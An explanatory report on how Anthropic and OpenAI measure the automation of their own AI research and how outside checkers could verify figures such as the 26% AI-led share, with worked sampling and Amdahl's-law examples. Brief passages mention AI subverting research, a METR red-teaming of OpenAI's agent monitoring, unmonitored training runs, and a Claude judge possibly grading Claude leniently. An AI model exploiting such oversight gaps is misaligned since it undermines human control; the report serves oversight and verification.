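# Independent verification of AI developers' figures on research automation

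## What AI developers report about automating their own research

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now use those systems to help build the next ones. AI research automation means the share of the work on new AI systems that AI does, and how far it does that work without people. In 2026 two of these companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), published figures on how much of their code AI writes, how much faster their researchers work with it, and how much of the research it does with little human direction. Only the companies hold the data behind these figures.

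Recursive self-improvement is the most extreme form of research automation, in which AI systems design and build their own successors and people no longer direct each step. Neither company claims to have reached this point. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would lead to an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop about the subject that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants, who came from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, worried that people would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and that faster progress would leave less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. They disagreed about how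 likely any of this was. Some observers see the use of AI in research as the start of the feedback loop Good described, while others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data alone will settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### What the work consists of

Toner and colleagues divide the work by job. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since used the list to sort the work its researchers hand to AI, and labels the six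 phases decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts as automation everything from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out the whole research process. Most current use falls in between, and much of it goes through coding agents, which are models that write code, run it, check the result and continue for many steps.

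Automation has also advanced unevenly across types of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers delegated more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, with large rises in technical help and run monitoring, but that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. Anthropic similarly reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but falls well short of them in choosing goals. Any single percentage for how much of a company's research is automated therefore depends on how much weight planning gets relative to execution.

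Figures on research automation also depend on the definitions used. Toner and colleagues restrict AI research to work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and count a use of AI as automation if it speeds that work up. Chan and colleagues include safety research, and count any use of AI to carry out part of the research as automation, whether or not it speeds the work up. A company that automated only its safety testing would be automating AI research under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Toner and colleagues'.

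### Three kinds of figure

A productivity figure counts activity or output. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared codebase.)

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with a model called Mythos Preview as they would without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway.

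An autonomy figure measures how much work AI does without human steering. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced one using Epoch AI's scale, which resembles the levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 relayed the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). According to ratings by Claude models, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It collaborated or did more in over 90% of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of the work measured.

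Converting one of these figures into another, such as code into uplift, requires further assumptions. Suppose an engineer spends half of a ten-day project writing code and the other half on meetings, design and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days, an uplift of about 1.8. If coding becomes instantaneous, the project takes five days, an uplift of 2. When a share *s* of the time goes to work that AI does not speed up, uplift cannot exceed 1/*s*. If AI sped up only coding, an eightfold uplift would require all other work to have taken no more than an eighth of the engineer's time beforehand, which is hard to believe of research staff.

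Part of the eightfold increase in code seems to be code that nobody would have written without AI. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but no manager would have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so crediting Claude with four years saved overstates the gain. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued more bluntly that AI lets people generate a lot of very low-value code with little effort. Thomas Kwa, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, has also argued that eight times the code need not mean eight times the research, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the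 true productivity gain.

Neither a large uplift nor heavy use of agents implies much autonomy. A researcher may get a large uplift from an agent while steering it minute by minute, with the AI leading none of the work. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this ratio as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

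People often confuse uplift with a fourth quantity, acceleration, which is how many times faster a company's models improve now than in an earlier period, whatever the cause. Staff could work four times faster while the models improved only a little faster, if computing power for experiments were the constraint. How much uplift it takes to double the pace is in dispute. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up everyone's labour about fivefold would double the pace, and that a fortyfold speed-up would far more than double it. A true fourfold uplift would therefore be far from enough by Anthropic's estimate but nearly enough by the Redwood paper's. In August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said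 that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

### Why only the developer can see

Outsiders can test a released model, but it is harder for them to observe how the company's staff use it, and the staff may be using a model that is not on sale. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public gets them. They also describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company. Public benchmarks show what a model can do on a set task, but Anthropic concedes that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

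Each kind of figure draws on private records. The count of merged code comes from the company's repository, the uplift estimate from employees the company chose and questioned, and the 26% from internal work records and messages on Slack, the office chat service. Checking whether staff are short of computing power, and so whether uplift can become acceleration, requires records of who used which chips for what. Chan and colleagues think outsiders could estimate some related quantities from public sources, and name the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power as feasible places to start. But these are inputs to research, and a company could keep both steady while AI took over most of the work.

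The public relies on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even invited reviewers depend on what the company chooses to share. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the section's case relied substantially on non-public evidence: internal evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR saw some of this evidence.

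### Three levels of verification

Verification means that someone outside the company checks whether a reported figure is right, using evidence the company does not control. "Right" can mean at least three things, and a figure may be right in one sense and wrong in another.

The least demanding check is whether the company computed the figure as it described. For the 26%, a checker would apply the same rating procedure to the same list of research tasks and the same records, and see whether the result is 26%. The check also has to cover the records themselves, because adding up an extract prepared by the company would confirm only the company's arithmetic.

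It is harder to check that the figure is valid, meaning that it measures what the company says it measures. An experienced researcher who watched the work might not agree that Claude had led it, and the list of tasks might mainly cover the parts of the research that leave a written trace. A Claude model might also rate other Claude models' work too generously, and rerunning the procedure would repeat that error. Someone with access to the repository could confirm the line count behind Anthropic's eightfold figure, but the count would still be a poor measure of productivity, as Anthropic says. Anyone with the 130 answers could likewise confirm the median behind the fourfold uplift, but it is unclear whether people can judge how much they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower.

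The most demanding level is independent agreement, where someone using a different method and different data arrives at a similar number. For uplift, that might be an experiment in which staff do some tasks with AI and some without. For acceleration, it might be the rate at which successive models improve, which outsiders can partly observe. The methods must not share a weakness, as they would if both relied on Claude as the judge. They must also measure the same quantity. Epoch AI has rated each task on its list from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it, but those ratings aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26%. Epoch AI rated what AI could do in general, while Anthropic rated what Claude did in one company in one month, so the two could differ and both be correct.

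### Why anyone wants a check

Rough figures did little harm while they were only talking points, but in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company published its measurements and methods days later so that other developers could use the methods. Anthropic said it aimed to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows". It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor such metrics. According to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the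 pace of automated AI development.

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track our progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, because some of the numbers are commercially sensitive. They suggest starting with the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also raise the possibility of requiring a minimum of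 human involvement, which would need a figure that regulators can rely on.

AI developers have reasons to prefer a high or a low figure. A high figure appeals to investors and recruits, who want to be with the leading company. It also appeals to customers, since Anthropic advertises the share of its own code written by the coding agent it sells. But if regulatory duties begin at some level of automation, a low figure postpones them. A company could lower its figure without lying, for example by having a person approve each step so that work AI "led" becomes work on which it "collaborated". Competition also gives companies a reason to publish less. When METR studied Anthropic's research speed in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records Anthropic's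 explanation that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

None of this shows that any published figure is dishonest. Anthropic attached warnings to both the eightfold and the fourfold figures, and OpenAI says its data are "hard to interpret". Errors can be unintentional, and they can make figures too low as well as too high. OpenAI's counts of agent use, for example, are too low because they leave out some tools.

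An accurate figure can also mislead by what it omits, which matters most when measuring a slowdown. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose computing power rose by 17.2%. Those models already used far more, so the rise offset about 85% of the fall. A regulator tracking only Astra-class models would have recorded a steep slowdown, even though the total computing power used for experiments barely changed.

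## How the published figures are calculated

A regulator who tracked only Astra-class models would have undercounted. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar choices about what to count in every figure they published on research automation. Several of those choices could change a figure by ten percentage points or more while the work inside the company stayed the same.

### Anthropic's automation index

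The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 nodes at several levels of detail, of which 378 are the finest categories. A Claude model then looked into how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, from AL0 to AL5. The 26% is the share of work at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads". Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), so any quirk in the method will affect the trend as well as the level.

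To get from several hundred ratings to one percentage, Anthropic has to decide how much each kind of task counts. IT之家 did not report the weights, and they could matter a great deal. Take an invented team with four kinds of task, one of which Claude leads:

| Task | Does Claude lead? | Researcher hours now | Hours people would need without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs | Yes | 5 | 30 |
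| Writing experiment code | No | 10 | 20 |
| Analysing results | No | 8 | 12 |
| Planning the next experiments | No | 12 | 13 |

Claude leads 25% of the work if each kind of task counts equally, 14% (5 of 35 hours) if tasks are weighted by the time researchers currently spend on them, and 40% (30 of 75 hours) if they are weighted by the time people would need without AI. All three weightings are defensible. If current time sets the weights, a task counts for less once Claude takes it over, because researchers spend less time on it, so the index rises slowly even if automation is spreading fast. Weighting by time without AI avoids this problem, but someone then has to guess how long people would take to do work they no longer do.

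The task list dates from July 2026. If Anthropic rated February's work against it, the rating leaves out tasks that staff had dropped by July and includes tasks that became worth doing only because Claude made them easier. Price indices have a similar problem, because the result depends on which shopping basket is used. A comment on Redwood Research's blog objects more generally that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a nearly useless measure, because having AIs changes what work a company does. The measure is useful to a regulator who wants to know whether people still steer the research, but the objection is a good reason not to read the index as a measure of speed.

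The headline figure also depends on the cutoff between collaborating and leading, which is a judgment about who steered. Since over 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates) or above, at least 64% was at AL3 exactly. If a slightly more generous grader moved one in ten of the AL3 ratings up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32%. The post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* lists what an outside check of the index would need: a common method, and validation of the Claude judge by a third party or by another company's model. Regrading a sample of the tasks would be the obvious first step.

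### OpenAI's agent hours and success rates

OpenAI calculates its ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to one human workday by adding up how long its agents ran, dividing by eight to get workdays, and comparing the total with the labour of its research organisation. eWeek calculates that this is 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, including the hours of subagents (agents that other agents start) and agents that run side by side. An agent that starts four subagents and works alongside them for an hour therefore adds five agent-hours.

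Runtime may fall as models improve. If next year's agents finished the same tasks in half the time, the ratio would halve even though the research was no less automated. The total also doesn't show how unevenly people use agents. In mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, while OpenAI put the 90th percentile above $7,000. By November some were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A few heavy users could therefore account for much of the 3.1. OpenAI also counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers", and any of them who seldom use agents pull the ratio down.

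OpenAI calculates experiments per researcher over a narrower group, its "active experimenters", and the figure reached a record in August 2026. The denominator excludes anyone who runs no experiments, so the figure could rise because occasional experimenters stopped. OpenAI also says its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which would allow more experiments even without better agents.

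The success rates are more informative about autonomy, but they involve more judgment. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. According to OpenAI figures relayed in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If the time estimates tend to be too high, short and easy tasks end up in the longer bands and raise the success rates there.

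For its September post, OpenAI excluded tasks whose true outcome was uncertain. Suppose the November figures follow the same rule, and that 20 of every 100 tasks were uncertain. Agents would have completed 37 of the remaining 80, or 46%. The true rate would be 37% if all the uncertain tasks were failures and 57% if all were successes. Readers would need to know how many tasks OpenAI excluded, and whether that number changed between March and October. Tasks with a clear outcome may also be the ones that suit agents best, because an agent can check its work against the test that determines the outcome.

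A change in the mix of tasks can raise the success rate even if agents get no better at anything. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of tasks writing inference code, the software that serves a trained model. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be 36% when run checks made up one task in five and 47% when they made up two in five. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI reports that researchers delegated notably more run monitoring between January and August. But researchers have also been delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the rate. Publishing the success rate and number of tasks for each type, along with the average, would let readers tell whether agents had improved or the mix had shifted toward easier tasks. The gap between 79% and 25% is also more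 useful to a regulator than the 46% average.

Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave its coding agent, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judges the sessions and counts one as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. Under that wording, a doubtful session counts as a failure, whereas OpenAI drops doubtful cases. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are rather than by how long they would take a person. Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% therefore do not show that Anthropic has the better agents.

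Another of Anthropic's measurements shows how far the choice of cases can move a figure. Its staff picked 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time. The second result is reassuring because it shows that the judge does not always side with Claude. But neither figure is the rate for ordinary research decisions, which include both kinds of moment in a proportion nobody knows.

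### Anthropic's code figures

Anthropic has given two figures for the share of its code written by Claude. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The measured figure, over 80% in May 2026, includes only lines merged into production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated files that no person typed.

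In October 2026 Infobae reported higher numbers from an Anthropic securities filing, a document in which a false figure can bring legal liability. According to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Together, these figures mean that the code not written by Claude could still be up to 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. Engineers who spend their days directing agents are very unlikely to be typing four times as much as before, so either Claude's true share is well above 90% or much of the remainder is auto-generated or untraced. The share also becomes a poor measure of change as it nears 100%. If people keep writing a fixed amount of code, a rise from 90% to 95% means that total output has doubled.

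The code-per-engineer figure depends on the baseline, the denominator and the kind of average. Anthropic gave the baseline for its eightfold figure as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat through 2024, so the starting year matters little, but a baseline that included 2025 would already contain part of the rise and give a smaller multiple. The denominator counts "active contributors", meaning anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. Salespeople who start writing small scripts with Claude would be included, and would probably pull the average down. Anthropic wrote of the "typical engineer", but Thomas Kwa reads the figure as total code divided by contributors, which a few very heavy users could push well above the median engineer's output.

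The jump between the two figures is odd. Code per person was about 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A multiple above 45 in the third quarter would mean that output grew more than fivefold in three months, after growing by well under half in the previous three. That is possible, but the filing's figure may also include code "contributions" that the earlier figure, limited to merged code, left out. Until someone reconciles the definitions, the four figures should not be treated as a single trend.

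As an alternative to counting lines, Epoch AI had three leading AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change merged into the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, a small but growing fraction of individual contributors' days produced more than 24 hours of work. The method handles wordy code better than a line count does, and anyone can repeat it because the repository is public. But it values a change by the time needed to make it by hand, regardless of how much anyone needed the change. It also depends on AI graders, and a company's private research code may be quite different.

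### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

The ten-day project in the previous section showed how work that AI does not speed up limits the gain. The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here *s* is the share of working time that AI speeds up (the previous section used the letter for the share it doesn't), and *k* is how many times faster AI makes that part. If half the work goes 8 times faster, the uplift is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. If that half goes 45 times faster, the uplift is only about 1.96. Making coding more than five times faster again raises the uplift by only about 10%, because coding already takes up just a ninth of the project's remaining time.

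The formula holds the rest of the work constant, but that work may change. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as engineers merge more code. If AI cuts five days of coding to about half a day but adds a day of review, the ten-day project takes over six and a half days, and the uplift falls from 1.8 to about 1.5. The formula also conflicts with Anthropic's measurement of code output. If every project still needed code and other work in the old proportions, and other work took half of everyone's time, engineers could at most double their code. Anthropic measured eight times as much code, so the mix of work must have changed.

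Kwa starts from that change and applies a standard production function from economics, Cobb-Douglas, in which research output is C^0.5 × N^0.5, where C is the amount of code and N the amount of other work. The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If N stays constant and C grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

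Kwa found that the estimated uplift changes little with the choice of function, although nobody knows how far extra code can make up for a lack of ideas or analysis. If code is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding became about 23 times faster per hour. Engineers would then spend about 17% of their time coding and the rest on whatever was holding them back, for an uplift of about 2.7. If code substitutes well, the same increase implies that coding became about five times faster and that engineers spend over 80% of their time on it, for an uplift of about 2.9. The two results are close because the amount of code people write already reflects both how fast they write it and how much of their time they think it deserves.

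The assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be is much easier to challenge. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the growth, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the argument, thinks that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines and that half the code might be nearly worthless. Useful code would then have grown only about two and a half times, which gives an uplift of about 1.6.

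Kwa's model also assumes that engineers divide their time so as to get the most research done. Some may write more code because they enjoy directing agents or because colleagues notice code. AI may also speed up throwaway scripts far more than the code that a large training run depends on. On the other hand, the model counts only AI's help with code, and AI surely helps with some analysis and writing too. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, and probably above 2. In October 2025, the writer on Redwood Research's blog who called much AI-written code low-value had guessed that the uplift would be below 2 even if AI wrote 90% of code.

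The 45-fold figure is a bigger problem for the argument than any of these objections. By the same square root, it would imply an uplift of 6.7. To convert uplift into the pace of research, Kwa borrows a rule in which pace grows with researchers' speed to the power 0.55, if computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2.8 then makes the pace about 1.8 times as fast, and 6.7 makes it nearly 2.9 times as fast. Redwood Research's blog estimates that doubling the pace takes an uplift of about five, so 6.7 would more than double it on that estimate too. Yet in August, midway through the same quarter, Anthropic still estimated that the pace had less than doubled. Most likely, either lines of code no longer track useful work at this volume, or the filing counts more kinds of code than the earlier figure did. In both cases, the 45-fold figure is unsuitable for a formula like Kwa's.

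### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

Of the metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026, none is a count of code. They argue that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that the metrics are most useful in combination. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while staff also found more defects in its work, for example, that would worry them more than either change alone. Most of their metrics need data or cooperation from inside the company:

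| Metric | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Run them on released models; unreleased ones need the company's permission |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Run them with their own participants, though not with company staff |
| Staff surveys of productivity | Write the questions; staff have to answer |
| How researchers divide their time | Build the tracking software; the company has to use it |
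| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Design a survey; the answers are inside |
| Defects that slip past review, AI subversion incidents, lists of what AI may do without approval | Little without internal records |
| Capital's share of research spending | Little without internal accounts |
| Researcher headcount, distribution of computing power | Make rough estimates from public sources |

The companies already publish something close to a few of these. According to the contents list of OpenAI's *The jagged frontier*, the company's November post has sections on researchers' views of AI, how they divide their time, and the cost of agents relative to human labour. Anthropic published the distribution of its computing power for one week in July 2026. Safety research received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that went to AI-led work. Chan and colleagues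 stress the question of whether automation speeds up safety research as much as work on capabilities. The 26% figure cannot show this, but Anthropic's percentages bear on it. However, they cover only one week and depend on what Anthropic classes as safety. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the 6% does not show how much effort goes into it.

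The most useful of these metrics for the dispute over code would be how researchers divide their time. Under Kwa's argument, engineers could produce eight times the code whether they spend 17% of their time coding or over 80%. Time records would show which figure is closer to the truth and whether review and planning now take up the hours that coding used to. The latter is an input to Amdahl's law that cannot be obtained by counting merged lines. Chan and colleagues consider time records harder to collect than data on headcount or computing power, but still among the more feasible metrics for a company to start with.

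## Checking the figures against logs and internal records

Most evidence about research automation already exists, because the software that researchers and agents use writes logs as they work, but developers would have to start collecting time records. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be neither practical nor socially acceptable with staff. A checker therefore finds much more detailed records of AI's work than of people's.

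This imbalance affects any figure that compares the two. In OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, software can time the agents to the second, but the length of a researcher's day is partly a guess, which even a perfect log of agent activity could not check. If OpenAI assumed eight hours and its researchers actually work ten, the ratio is about 2.5.

### What each record can support

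| Record | Figures it can support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version control (the history of changes to the code) | Share of code written by AI, code per engineer | Whether anyone needed the code |
| Agent transcripts | Autonomy figures, success rates, how often people stepped in | Thinking and discussion away from the keyboard |
| Meters of agent runtime and spending | Agent-hours per human workday, spending per researcher | Whether the work was any good |
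| Compute scheduling and billing | Experiments per researcher, division of chips among projects | The purpose of a run, unless someone labelled it |
| Dates of internal deployment | Which model a figure describes, and when a speed-up could have begun | How much staff used the model |
| Internal messages | Supporting evidence for autonomy figures, such as fewer requests for help | Conversations in person |
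| Staff lists and payroll | The "per researcher" in any ratio | What each person spent the day on |

None of these records measures uplift, because they show how long a project took with AI but not how long the same people would have needed without it. Anthropic (2025) studied usage data from its coding agent alongside a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and 53 interviews. Such usage data can show whether people who report heavy use are heavy users, but it can't test their estimates of the time they saved.

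Version control records are more reliable about what changed than about who wrote it. In Git, the most widely used system, the author's own computer supplies the author's name and the date of each change. Agents often add a line naming themselves as co-author, but an engineer can delete it, and code that someone copies from a chat window has no such line. A checker could test the attribution by searching agent transcripts for the code in a sample of merged changes. For dates, the checker should use the server's record of when each change arrived.

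Compute records have a similar weakness. A scheduler logs which model ran, on how many chips and for how long, but not the purpose of the run. OpenAI reports that most of the computing power in its Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments between July 20 and August 6, 2026 went to testing safety and security improvements. Someone who saw only the chip-hours would have counted those runs as ordinary work on a new model. So anyone checking Anthropic's figure for the share of computing power spent on safety would have to pick some runs and ask what they were for.

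Figures on research automation describe a company's use of particular models, so the dates of internal deployment matter. To test whether a new model sped up research, an outsider would need the date staff first got it, not its public release date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models as of July 15. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

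Messages are the hardest records to quantify, but they can show that a figure doesn't match daily life at the company. OpenAI reports that daily posts fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance also declined at teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. A checker with access to the message system could test this by counting posts in every support channel.

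### Fixing the population and looking for gaps

To check the claim that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, the company and the checker have to agree in writing what the 26% is a share of before anyone looks at a grade. They need to settle which teams and which month it covers, what counts as one task and how much each task weighs. Counting agent sessions won't give the number of tasks, because one session can contain five tasks and one task can run over ten sessions. Figures for code also depend on what is counted. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog took a claim about AI writing 90% of code to refer to "what gets committed to relevant repositories", so the figure depends on which repositories are relevant. If the company chooses the repositories after seeing the results, it can pick the set that gives the figure it prefers.

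The developer then freezes the list of tasks. Because the list comes from the developer's own logs, a task that was never logged cannot be sampled. The checker therefore compares the logs with records that others keep. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has copies of its bills. If it has its own data centres, electricity bills and chip invoices give a rougher total of its computing use. If staff use another company's model, that company's invoices show how much they use it.

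Suppose the cloud provider billed 10 million chip-hours for the month and the company's scheduler logged 9.2 million. Providers often charge for reserved chips that sit idle, which may account for part of the gap. The company should explain each part, and the checker should test the explanations against the provider's data. If the unexplained part came from unlogged work that made up 8% of all the research work, the true share of AI-led work could be anywhere from 24% (if AI led none of the unlogged work) to 32% (if it led all of it). Drawing a bigger sample from the list would not narrow that range. The bill is only a rough guide to how much work is missing, because a day of planning uses no chips and one training run may use millions of chip-hours.

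A company can understate the share of tasks that Claude led by omitting far fewer tasks than it would need to omit to overstate it. If Claude led 20% of tasks, the company would have to omit 23% of all tasks, none of them led by Claude, to report 26%. If Claude led 26%, the company could report 20% by omitting 7.5% of all tasks, all of them led by Claude.

Records can also have unplanned gaps. In October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported for METR in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that OpenAI had not been monitoring some of its training runs when their test began.

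### Drawing a sample and regrading it

The checker, not the company, draws the sample, ideally with a random number that neither side could know when the company froze the list. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With *p* = 0.26 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is about 2.7 percentage points either way. Halving the margin requires sampling four times as many tasks. The size of the full list hardly matters: the margin for a sample of 1,000 is 2.6 points if the list has 15,000 tasks and 2.7 if it has 15 million.

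The formula holds only if the checker picks every task separately. Picking some researchers and reading many tasks from each is quicker, because the checker has fewer projects to learn. But one person's tasks tend to resemble each other, so each extra task adds less information. If the checker read 20 tasks from each of 50 researchers, and tasks by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the margin would grow to about 4.6 points.

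Experienced AI researchers and a model from a different developer then grade the sampled tasks without seeing the company's grades. The checker should also remove dates and model names where possible, because a grader may expect more autonomy in a task from August than in one from February. Using an outside model only partly corrects for any leniency Claude may show toward its own work, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Two of the researchers should grade some of the same tasks to measure how often people disagree. If they often disagree about whether Claude "led" a task or "collaborated" on it, the definition needs work before anyone can check the percentage.

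Even careful graders see only what the records contain. If a researcher spends a morning working out an experiment on a whiteboard and then gives the agent a two-line instruction, the transcript will show the agent doing nearly everything from a high-level prompt, which is how the scale defines AI in the lead. Verifiers could estimate how often this happens by asking the researchers behind a few dozen of the sampled tasks how the work came about.

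Graders for Anthropic's index rated kinds of task rather than single tasks. A kind of task that Claude usually leads will include some tasks where a person had to step in, so a checker who grades single tasks could get a somewhat different share even if Anthropic made no mistakes.

A sample is also good at finding plain errors. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 26%, and the checker would need about 3,000 entries for a 95% chance. False entries that change the headline figure are much easier to find, because there have to be many of them. To turn a true 20% into 26% by relabelling, a company would have to change 6% of the entries, and a random sample of 50 would probably include at least one of those. All this assumes that the checker can recognise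 a wrong entry on seeing it.

Some errors can be found just by recounting. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one, and called this a significant issue with the presentation. Nobody could have found the error from the published summary alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make, had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence.

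### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If two people each spend 20 minutes grading every task, 1,000 tasks take about 670 hours. A checker might instead have a model grade everything and use people to measure how often the model is wrong. The checker needs to know both the model's sensitivity, which is the proportion of AI-led tasks that it labels AI-led, and its specificity, which is the proportion of all other tasks that it labels not AI-led.

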